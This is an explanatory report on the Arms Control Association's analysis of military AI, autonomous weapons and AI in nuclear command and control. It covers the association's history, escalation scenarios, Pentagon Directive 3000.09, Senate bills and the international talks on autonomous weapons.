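# The Arms Control Association on Military AI, Autonomous Weapons and Nuclear Command

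## What the Arms Control Association is and how it came to work on military AI

The Arms Control Association (ACA) is a nonprofit membership organization in Washington, D.C., that works to limit and reduce nuclear, chemical, biological and some conventional weapons. It publishes a monthly magazine, *Arms Control Today*, and lobbies the US Congress. Since about 2018 its writers have also argued for limits on the military uses of artificial intelligence. They worry most that AI and other new weapons could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one, or distort the information a president would use to decide whether to launch.

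### Origins, money and methods

ACA began in 1971 as a project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and became independent the following year. Many of its founders were former officials who had negotiated the early nuclear agreements. William Foster, the first board chair, had worked on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty. His successor, Gerard Smith, had been the chief US negotiator of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

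The Arms Control Association (ACA) has long opposed particular weapons technologies. Its *50 Years of History and Accomplishments* records campaigns against the MX missile in 1979, President Reagan's planned missile shield in 1984, and a nuclear warhead for destroying buried targets in the early 2000s. ACA warned that the shield would be costly and destabilizing, and its writers now call AI destabilizing too. The chronology is ACA's own, and other groups fought the same campaigns, so its claims of credit need some caution. It does include defeats, such as the failed attempt to win Senate approval of a complete ban on nuclear testing.

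Daryl Kimball has been executive director since 2001. *Honoring 25 Years on the Arms Control Front Lines* (Countryman, 2026) marked the anniversary in the magazine's September 2026 issue. Thomas Countryman, a retired diplomat who once ran the State Department's arms control work, chairs ACA's board. He calls ACA a "think and do" tank and complains of financial pressure on groups like it.

The Arms Control Association (ACA) took in $1,490,547 and spent $1,689,329 in the year to June 2025, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*. Contributions made up 88 percent of the income. The deficit was the fourth in a row and the second of roughly $200,000. Income has been below $2 million every year since 2011. Cause IQ's *The Arms Control Association (ACA)* gives a staff of 11 for the year to June 2023.

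Members of the Arms Control Association pay dues and receive its magazine. Larger sums come from foundations, including Carnegie Corporation of New York, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment. The association also lists the German foreign office and a Canadian government program as donors.

ACA calls itself nonpartisan, while InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls it left-of-center. Both descriptions have some basis. In 2007, Barack Obama, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican, introduced a bill that drew on an ACA proposal, and ACA later attacked the cost of the plans developed under Obama to rebuild the US arsenal. But its fiercest disputes have been with Republican administrations, over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defenses and Donald Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran.

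In July 2026, the staff responded in a fairly typical way to a new nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia that ACA thought too lax. Within 24 hours, they sent a memo to every congressional office and issued a press statement urging Congress to block or amend the deal. Countryman commented to Politico. Kimball described the response to members in an ACA newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

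On issues that develop more slowly, ACA publishes short policy papers called issue briefs and holds public briefings. It also asks members to act. In October 2025, Kimball emailed supporters about New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, under a heading about the 100 days it had left. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### How AI joined the agenda

Michael Klare did more than anyone else to bring the subject in. From 1985 to 2018 he was professor of peace and world security studies at a group of five colleges and universities in Massachusetts. He then became a senior visiting fellow at ACA, with emerging technologies as his field, and he is also secretary of its board. Kimball conceived a series for the magazine called "Arms Control Tomorrow," and Klare wrote it:

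- December 2018: an overview of emerging military technologies and the debate about them.
- March 2019: autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and the laws of war.
- June 2019: hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way.
- November 2019: cyberattacks as a route to nuclear escalation.
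- April 2020: the automation of military command, including nuclear command.
- December 2020: a strategy for controlling all of these.

The Arms Control Association began working on AI as one of several emerging technologies. Its *Emerging Technology* page still defines the field broadly, as technical developments that could transform warfare in unpredictable and destabilizing ways, and lists AI alongside hypersonic, cyber and anti-satellite weapons. In the same years, the magazine's news pages covered the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's first ethical principles for AI.

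At a conference at Georgetown University in September 2019, Klare asked Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whether he had any doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan answered that nobody was a stronger proponent of AI across the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause," and that it was nuclear command. Klare (2023) opens *Assessing the Dangers* with this exchange. Seven years after the conference, Shanahan, by then retired, was the featured speaker at an ACA briefing on AI in nuclear operations.

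Between March 2021 and December 2022, ACA held five online workshops on the new technologies, each with 12 to 20 former officials, policy experts and engineers. The German foreign ministry paid for them through a project of the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The ministry already had a view on the subject, having hosted a conference on arms control for new technologies in November 2020. *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (Klare 2020) praised that conference as an important start. Two reports followed in 2023. One was Klare's revision of his articles. The other, *Arms Control Tomorrow* (Bugos 2023), drew on the workshops. Shannon Bugos was then ACA's senior policy analyst, a post Xiaodon Liang has since taken over.

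ACA's focus then narrowed to nuclear command. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a $500,000 grant in October 2025 to ACA and two partners for practical safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. Even split three ways, the grant is large for an organization with an income of $1.5 million. The project is called Firebreaks, and the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page describes its aim as a menu of specific policies, which the partners will test in tabletop exercises. In July 2026 Kimball spoke about AI and nuclear command at a meeting of Nobel laureates, AI developers and nuclear experts in Italy. The next month he told members that ACA was strengthening its capacity to work on AI, and asked them for a special gift to support it.

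Klare was warning about machines in nuclear command in April 2020, more than five years before the Carnegie grant. It therefore seems unlikely that the association, which is short of money, took up the issue only because it attracts funding, as a skeptic could suggest.

### Deterrence, and the system behind it

Most of ACA's writing on AI assumes some knowledge of nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. A shop that prosecutes every thief relies on deterrence, but it also relies on honest customers trusting that they won't be arrested. Similarly, nuclear deterrence requires a government to believe both that attacking would bring ruin and that holding back will keep it safe.

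Deterrence also depends on having weapons that would survive an attack. If one country could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons by surprise, it would have no retaliation to fear. Nuclear powers therefore keep a second-strike force of weapons, such as those on submarines or mobile launchers, that they expect to survive an attack and can use to retaliate. Submarines serve this purpose only while the enemy cannot find them. Bugos points out that an unarmed surveillance drone could therefore weaken a second-strike force merely by helping to locate it.

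Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Without it, a crisis can resemble a bank run, in which depositors break a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money because they suspect others are about to. A leader who believes that an enemy is about to destroy his missiles is similarly tempted to use them while he still can, even if neither side wanted a war. Klare uses "strategic stability" more narrowly, to mean the avoidance of nuclear first use in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to strengthen stability with agreements such as the 1963 hotline between their leaders and, from 1972, limits on their arsenals.

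All of this depends on what leaders know and how quickly they know it. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the ground later pick up the missiles or warheads in flight.
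2. Officers at warning centers judge whether the signal is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
3. Senior commanders confer with the president and lay out the options. A military aide with a briefcase of plans and communications equipment is always close by.
4. The president, who alone has the authority to order a launch, decides whether to do so, and identifies himself with a code.
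5. Commanders send the order to crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is authentic before they carry it out.

A missile fired from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine offshore would take much less. After the first two steps, the president may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The president needs a warning system that detects every real attack and never raises a false alarm, because no one can recall a ballistic missile launched by mistake.

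Software can play a part in this sequence well before the president decides, by sorting sensor data, estimating an enemy's intentions or drafting the list of options. A rule that only a human may make the decision still allows all of these uses, which is why much of ACA's recent work concerns software that provides warning and advice.

### Whose view is it?

*Arms Control Today* prints editorials, news and articles by outsiders. None of these is formally a statement by the Arms Control Association, though it is easy to quote them that way. Each issue carries a notice, which the association repeated in December 2026, that the opinions in the magazine belong solely to their authors and not to the association, its board or its staff.

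Despite that notice, readers can safely treat the magazine's editorials as ACA's position. Kimball usually writes them, and he is both the organization's director and the magazine's publisher, according to the Arms Control Association's *Daryl Kimball* biography. His September 2026 editorial, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), makes the same case as the newsletter he had sent to members a month earlier. In both, he accepts the principle that a human must remain "in the loop" for any nuclear launch but calls it insufficient.

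News stories need to be read differently. The September issue also reported that Nobel laureates had called for slowing the AI and nuclear arms races. That story is evidence only of what the laureates want. Kimball attended their meeting and endorses their appeal, but the source for that is his editorial.

Outside authors express their own views rather than ACA's, and Shanahan is the best example. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026) appears on ACA's website, and he wrote a feature for the magazine in 2025. He shares ACA's anxiety about AI in nuclear command, but he told Klare in 2019 that he wanted AI throughout the rest of the Defense Department, a position ACA has never endorsed. His doubts are useful to ACA partly because he is otherwise enthusiastic about military AI.

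The staff reports fall somewhere in between. Klare writes in his preface as "we at the Arms Control Association," while Bugos's report includes a notice that her views are not necessarily the board's.

ACA's larger purpose shapes everything it publishes on AI. Its board said in February 2024 that it seeks to challenge the idea that a few states' possession of nuclear weapons, and their threats to use them, offer a sustainable approach to peace. Kimball's editorial describes deterrence as "already uncertain and unsustainable" before AI makes it worse. Someone who holds this view will give less weight than a Pentagon planner would to the possibility that better software might make deterrence safer, for example by catching a false alarm. ACA's writers do acknowledge possible benefits. Bugos accepts that improved surveillance could help stabilize a conflict, and Klare says he aims to balance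 a debate that has focused mostly on the benefits.

ACA's remedies reflect the same purpose. Kimball's proposals for reducing AI risk include an agreement that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He urged much the same on the military's nuclear command at a conference in Omaha in 2009, when AI was not the issue. A reader who thinks that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace since 1945 could therefore accept all of ACA's warning about faulty machine advice and still reject that proposal. Its age is not a reason to reject it, though. Kimball pairs it with a move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a president more time and so a better chance of catching both human and machine errors.

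## The argument that new weapons technology could turn a conventional war nuclear

ACA made its fullest case that new weapons could cause a nuclear war in *Assessing the Dangers*, the 2023 report by Klare. He fears that a major power will fire nuclear weapons during a conventional war because its leaders wrongly believe that a nuclear attack on them is beginning. He does not expect any major power to start a nuclear war on purpose, since each knows that retaliation would devastate it.

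### Four technologies, four routes

The report examines autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and automated battlefield decision-making. A 2020 strategy article by Klare had already outlined how each could lead to nuclear use. Most of these scenarios involve entanglement, the sharing of sensors, networks or bases by conventional and nuclear forces, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Klare takes the term from James Acton, a security analyst at the Carnegie Endowment. Militaries share these systems because it is cheaper and more convenient than building separate ones.

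Swarms of autonomous drones might hunt an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Even the prospect of this could lead the enemy to keep its nuclear weapons on high alert, which would make an accidental launch more likely. Klare also imagines a drone ship or aircraft that loses contact with its controllers and automatically fires at a command center deep inside enemy territory.

A defender would be unsure what incoming hypersonic missiles carried and what they were meant to destroy. Russia's Kinzhal and probably China's DF-17 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Their purpose could be unclear because a radar station or command center may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The American versions are conventional, but an enemy might not believe that, and even a conventional missile could destroy a nuclear warning radar.

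A cyberattack could cut a government off from its nuclear forces just as a war began. Even unactivated malware might do harm, because leaders who found it would doubt whether their warning systems or weapons still worked. Klare also describes a slower escalation, in which two countries attack each other's power grids and banks until one of them turns to missiles.

Automated decision-making means software that gathers sensor data and proposes responses. The Pentagon's main program of this kind, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), is for conventional forces, but officials intend to connect it to nuclear command. Klare worries that data from a conventional battle could then flow automatically into nuclear threat assessments and raise the alert level.

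### The premises and their evidence

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The new technologies speed up combat.
2. They threaten nuclear forces and the links through which leaders command them, or appear to.
3. Leaders under attack therefore have less time to decide and more reason to fear a first strike.
4. So the risk that one of them will use nuclear weapons rises.

Premise 1 has the best evidence. In a US Air Force test in September 2020, software interpreted sensor data, chose a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile. The official in charge said that people relaying messages could not have done it. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, where US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks.

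One of Klare's figures is wrong, though. He writes that leaders might have as little as five minutes to assess an attack, because a hypersonic glider would cover 2,000 miles in that time. That would require a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, more than 30 times the speed of sound. The report's tables give the DF-17 a top speed of Mach 10, at which 2,000 miles would take about a quarter of an hour. In five minutes at that speed, it would cover only several hundred miles.

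Klare supports premise 2 with statements from two senior officers. Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed in 2020 that nuclear command would operate within significant parts of JADC2. In March 2022 Adm. Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, told senators that the two systems had to overlap "to a great extent." The evidence on cyberattacks is weaker. Press investigations have described American sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and North Korean missile tests, but neither was an attack on nuclear command. Klare reports that the major powers are believed to have planted malware in each other's command networks, but he cites no documented case.

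Premise 3 rests partly on official statements. The 2018 US nuclear policy listed attacks on nuclear command among the non-nuclear attacks that American nuclear weapons should deter, so at least one government has treated such an attack as a possible reason for nuclear use. Russia's foreign minister said in 2022 that his country had developed hypersonic weapons because it feared American missile defenses, which suggests that worry about losing the ability to retaliate is real. But the evidence for how a leader would interpret an ambiguous strike in the first few minutes comes from scenarios.

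Premise 4 is also uncertain. No war between nuclear-armed states has turned nuclear, so there is no record from which to estimate how much the risk has grown. Klare himself says of the cyber routes that "none of this can be predicted in advance." The argument also depends on leaders believing that waiting is worse than firing, which he doesn't list as a separate step. Short warning times are therefore much more dangerous when a country expects to lose its second-strike force.

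### A strike on the wrong command post

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), an issue brief by Klare and Liang, describes how decision-support software could contribute to such a crisis. Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, have just begun fighting, and A wants to weaken B's army without attacking its nuclear forces.

1. A's software combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals, and searches for the strikes that would most disrupt B's conventional units.
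2. It ranks one command post near the top, because much of B's army takes orders through it. B also uses the post to relay orders to nuclear missile crews, but the software lacks data on that link, or its programmers gave the link too little weight.
3. A's planners would normally check every target for this danger. They have a long list and little time, and they assume that the software has already done it.
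4. A destroys the post. B's leaders lose contact with some of their missile crews and cannot tell whether A meant to cut them off.
5. Fearing that a nuclear strike will follow, B sends its mobile launchers out of their bases.
6. A's sensors detect the movement, and A's leaders see what looks like preparation for a nuclear attack. Both sides now have a reason to fire first.

The mistaken strike and the gap in oversight come from the brief, and the later steps follow the reasoning in Klare's earlier report. AI matters most in steps 2 and 3. Human planners using paper maps could make the same mistake, and Klare and Liang acknowledge that software might assess options faster and more thoroughly than people do. A program with a full list of shared command posts could well be safer than a tired staff officer.

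Nobody can give the software a full list of the links in nuclear command networks, because nuclear powers keep the layout of those networks secret. Software has improved greatly since 2023, which weakens Klare's complaint that the technology is immature. A better model might infer some of the hidden links, but its users could not know that it had found them all.

### Mobile launchers before submarines

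Analysts have long speculated that underwater drones waiting in narrow sea passages could track missile submarines. Klare's 2023 report treated submarines and mobile launchers together as possible targets. In November 2024, he and Liang argued that launchers on land may become vulnerable before submarines do.

Tracking submarines across the open ocean still depends on immature technologies, such as laser ranging and the detection of small magnetic disturbances. An attacker looking for a mobile launcher on land needs constant surveillance and knowledge of how missile crews operate. Swarms of reconnaissance drones could help with both, if algorithms combined their findings with radar, satellite and electronic data. Analysts already give mobile launchers a low chance of surviving a first strike.

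The Arms Control Association brief warns that if one country showed it could find and destroy launchers, a rival that depended on them might put more warheads on missiles it could fire on warning of an attack, before the attack arrived. It also warns that drones deep inside a country's airspace during a crisis might look like the start of an attack, even if they were unarmed, and that a malfunctioning drone that damaged a launcher would look even worse.

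The war with Iran offers some evidence. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find them. Drones can evidently hunt such weapons, but this hunt lasted for months, and a disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly every launcher almost at once. It is therefore plausible that launchers are becoming more exposed, but unproven that anyone could safely attempt such a strike. Klare's argument depends only on launchers becoming more exposed, because a government may act on its fear of a first strike long before an enemy is able to carry one out.

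In the Arms Control Association's September 2026 editorial, Kimball warned that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could strike nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. As an example, he wrote that India "launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan." He named no target and cited no source, and it is unclear whether he meant that the weapons were autonomous or only that they hit something nuclear-related. "Nuclear-related" could mean anything from a warhead store to an air base that also hosts nuclear-capable aircraft. The claim is therefore an assertion, not a documented example. Even if the claim is true, it would support only part of his warning, since Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

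### Objections and replies

DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns* summarized Klare's report for defense professionals but quoted no outside critics. ACA's own writers are more useful here because they concede several points.

Better sensors can calm a crisis, because a leader who can see that no missiles have left their silos has less reason to fire. Bugos grants this but replies that extra information helps only if people have time to check it, and that software sifting huge amounts of data may produce false alarms. The effect also depends on what the sensors watch. A drone that follows mobile launchers may frighten the other side even as it reassures its owner, whereas a satellite that detects missile launches provides reassurance without endangering anyone.

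Much of the danger also predates the technology. Intercontinental ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speed, and striking a shared command post with an ordinary bomb would be just as confusing as striking it with a hypersonic missile. Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in May 2022 that the few hypersonic missiles Russia had used in Ukraine had not had game-changing effects.

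Bugos agrees that some of these capabilities are not new, and in 2020 Klare wrote that they play an "additive role" in increasing an existing risk. Hypersonic gliders do add to that risk because they fly below the view of many warning radars and can change course, so a defender may learn their target very late. Still, if entanglement is the underlying problem, separating conventional from nuclear networks would probably help more than restricting any single weapon.

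Limits on these technologies would also be hard to verify, as Klare and Bugos both admit. Inspectors can count bombers and missiles but not malware, and governments will not open their command networks to rivals. Bugos answers that even unverified agreements can prevent misunderstandings, and that AI may provide new tools for verification.

### From raising awareness to binding agreements

Because no single treaty could cover all four technologies, Klare proposes a series of steps, with the easiest first:

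1. **Awareness:** research, public education and hearings in Congress on the dangers.
2. **Unofficial talks:** meetings of scientists and arms control experts from rival countries, which former officials could later join. Pugwash, an international organization of scientists, held one on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019.
3. **Unilateral and joint measures:** steps that a country can take alone or with like-minded states, such as separating its nuclear and conventional networks or finding a way to signal that a missile carries a conventional warhead.
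4. **Strategic stability talks:** discussions among officials, officers and technical experts of the United States, Russia and China.
5. **Agreements:** non-binding ones at first, then treaties.

The 2020 version put official talks before unilateral measures. Klare reversed the order in 2023, probably because President Biden had suspended the talks with Russia after it invaded Ukraine. His priorities for binding agreements are bans on cyber and missile attacks against nuclear command, measures to prevent swarm attacks on second-strike forces, and strict limits on automated decision-support systems.

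As an early step toward those agreements, he suggests that the leaders of the major nuclear powers jointly pledge not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command. The pledge would not have to be a treaty. On verification, he relies on Acton's argument that each country would be scanning its own networks anyway and could respond in kind if it caught an intruder.

That is a risky form of enforcement, because responding in kind would mean attacking the other side's nuclear command, which the pledge is meant to prevent. It also requires judging the intruder's purpose, and Bugos points out that detecting an intruder reveals little about whether the aim is to steal information or do damage. American and Chinese experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment suggested a broader promise that would also rule out spying in core nuclear networks, so that any intrusion would be a violation. This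 rule would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would have to give up a valuable source. US policy had meanwhile become more permissive. In 2018 the Trump administration gave commanders advance approval for some offensive cyber operations, and Biden reportedly kept the policy while adding a review of large ones.

### What "Arms Control Tomorrow" added

Bugos's companion report came out in May 2023, three months after Klare's. It drew on five workshops. In each, participants defined a technology and discussed its risks, then considered ways to reduce them, and afterwards broke into small groups. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The organizers kept the risks that participants mentioned repeatedly and with great concern. The report is a useful record of what experts worry about, but readers cannot tell how many held a given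 view or who disagreed.

The report covers six technologies, adding anti-satellite weapons to Klare's list and treating drones separately from autonomous weapons. It groups the dangers under four headings: faster conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. In a new example of uncertainty, a country could test an anti-satellite weapon and use the debris to disguise an attack on satellites that serve an enemy's nuclear command.

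Bugos estimates that hotlines, shared definitions, norms, unilateral steps and exchanges of information could come within five years, while more formal arrangements might need ten or more. Participants made crisis hotlines a top priority for every technology, although hotlines work only if the other side answers. They also suggested rules to keep drones away from missile silos, mobile launchers and the likely locations of nuclear-armed submarines, which would directly address the threat to second-strike forces.

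Bugos's best example of a unilateral step that spread is the American promise of April 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites. Seven countries made the same promise within months, and more than 150 voted that December for a UN resolution supporting it. But China, Russia and India, the only other countries that had carried out destructive tests, had not made the promise by the time she wrote.

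## Human control over autonomous weapons: Pentagon policy, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

ACA wants binding limits on autonomous weapons mainly because one might attack a nuclear command post or missile launcher by mistake. Most other supporters of a treaty are concerned about harm to civilians. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids strikes whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

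Klare discussed these rules in the magazine in March 2019, and like many critics he doubts that a machine can apply them. Better software can solve the perceptual problem of recognizing a tank, but deciding whether destroying it justifies the likely deaths in the house beside it requires weighing one value against another. Under the law, a person is expected to answer for that decision.

### A drone that loses its radio link

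Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a battlefield for two hours and attack armored vehicles while an operator watches its video. After 40 minutes the enemy jams the radio link, and a little later the drone's software classifies an object as a tank. Whether the drone may attack depends on how much human control the rules require.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats have explained at the UN that a commander can exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to send the weapon, without anyone steering it by hand. If officials have approved a drone as an autonomous weapon, it may therefore attack while it is still within the time and area the commander intended. If they approved it only as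 a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks targets that a person has selected, it may finish an attack its operator had ordered but may not pick a new target.

Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control." The phrase has no agreed definition, but they usually mean that a person must understand how the weapon will behave, know the circumstances of the attack and be able to stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. On a strict reading, a drone may not attack if nobody can see what it has found or call it off. A looser reading might let it attack for a few minutes over empty desert, where the person who launched it could predict the result. When diplomats discussed a draft text in early 2026, one delegation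 wanted to prohibit all weapons that don't allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project. States could still disagree about whether a ban in those words covered the desert attack.

ACA's own demand is easier to apply. In the Arms Control Association brief of November 2024, Klare and Liang called for binding rules that would require human oversight of autonomous weapons at all times and the automatic shutdown of any weapon that lost radio contact with its controllers. A drone that lost contact would have to shut down regardless of what it had found. But for weapons still in contact, ACA's rule may be looser than the campaigners' standard, because oversight can mean a person "on the loop," who can interrupt an attack but doesn't have to approve each target.

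Klare and Liang don't explain what inactivation means for an aircraft in flight, which could crash, land, fly home or disarm its warhead. They also don't address the obvious military objection that an enemy with a cheap jammer could cut the link and so disable every drone within range. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that both armies have fitted some drones with software that completes the final approach alone. If the operator chose the target before the link failed, letting the drone finish would sacrifice little human control, so a narrower rule against selecting new targets after losing contact might be easier to defend.

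ACA may already be moving away from the shutdown rule. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, his speech to the Nobel laureates' meeting in Italy, Kimball (2026) again demanded binding rules and constant human oversight but left out the automatic shutdown. He added strict compliance with international law and used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control." He gave no reason for the omission, and a speech about nuclear weapons had little room for such detail.

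### What the directive requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Many people take it for a ban on autonomous weapons, or for a rule that a human must approve every shot. It is neither. Its main requirements are:

- **Testing:** developers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- **Limits:** the weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek further instructions.
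- **Review:** senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the military fields them.
- **Training and law:** users must understand the weapon's limits and follow the law of war.

Some weapons don't need the senior review, including supervised defenses that shoot down missiles attacking a base or ship.

The 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to MTQ News' *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023), a blog summary of a Pentagon news service announcement. The summary attributes the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. The new text updated the list of reviewing officials, created a working group to advise them and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

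The revision still did not define "appropriate." Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, cites *Arms Control Today*'s March 2023 coverage of the revision when noting that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition." American officials regard the vagueness as useful because a ship's missile defense and a drone over a city call for different amounts of judgment. That is reasonable, but the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon has broken the rule.

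### Congress and the order to rewrite the directive

Liang's article, a news story in the July/August 2026 issue, describes an attempt to put more detail into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill, with a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. They would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add requirements that someone could check:

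- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate data from it, and intervene or stop it.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The committee also wanted to write the directive's review process into law and ban the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and did not oppose autonomous weapons. Its plan relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

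These rules come closer than the directive to what ACA wants, but Liang's account mentions no duty to shut down a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, and a manual override is little help when the operator's signals can't reach the drone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what human judgment would look like. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares it with several rival Senate bills and finds that none fully defines "meaningful human control" or specifies how much time and information an operator needs.

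A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin includes a different kind of test, which requires that a weapon's error rate not exceed that of trained human operators. The jammed drone might well pass, since the test doesn't require anyone to be watching. This will be a growing difficulty for ACA as software improves, because a demand for human oversight at all times needs a justification that still holds when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person.

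Klare told Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, that another of the bills, by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, was "ambitious" because it set out a broad framework for the military's future use of AI. The bill would not restrict semi-autonomous weapons or systems for defensive purposes.

The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Liang called final passage of the Senate rules uncertain. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, said the rules were still in draft in mid-October. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they complained about dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation." If Congress does not finish the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the rules will lapse and senators will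 have to start again.

The administration has meanwhile been loosening its policies. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic, an AI developer, refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. On June 5 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, followed by annual reviews.

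The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would balance rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy might manipulate a weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops (Gallego, 2026). Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions and keeping their basic approach. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, but it is certainly enthusiastic about the weapons. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

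### The Political Declaration and its missing sentence

The United States has offered other governments voluntary guidelines, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it agree to steps such as legal reviews, testing, training and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

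Kimball objects that a government can drop a voluntary promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, which is when the promise matters most. "Changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate," he told the meeting in Italy. He added that efforts to promote the declaration had stalled under Trump. The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 also supports his point, since it reopened the main American policy on these weapons with one signature.

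Governments can also leave treaties, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the treaty limiting missile defenses. But he had to give six months' notice, and other governments could see what he was doing. ACA also sees some value in voluntary measures. Klare's sequence of steps puts non-binding agreements before treaties, so the objection is to governments that treat guidelines as a substitute for law.

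The State Department's first version of the declaration, published in February 2023, included a sentence asking governments to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version, from November 2023, omits that sentence. Shanahan (2025) noted in the magazine article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the final text never mentions nuclear weapons.

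The Arms Control Association brief of November 2024 describes the declaration as recommending humans "in the loop" for all nuclear decisions. The first version did, but the final version, by then a year old, had dropped the recommendation. In an endnote to his July 2026 speech, Kimball quoted the sentence and correctly noted that the published text no longer has it. The mistake matters because the brief lists the declaration among the existing safeguards and then argues that they don't go far enough. The declaration provides no nuclear safeguard, so the case for going further is stronger than Klare and Liang realized. Neither Shanahan nor Kimball explains why the sentence was removed.

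Similar wording appeared again in September 2024 at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These international summits began in The Hague in 2023, and the 2026 summit met in A Coruña, Spain. REAIM documents are also non-binding. Kimball credits the summits with important work but thinks that they cover too many subjects to deal with nuclear weapons properly and that they lack American, Russian and Chinese support.

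### The talks in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the CCW, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind, and supporters of a treaty want to add one on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

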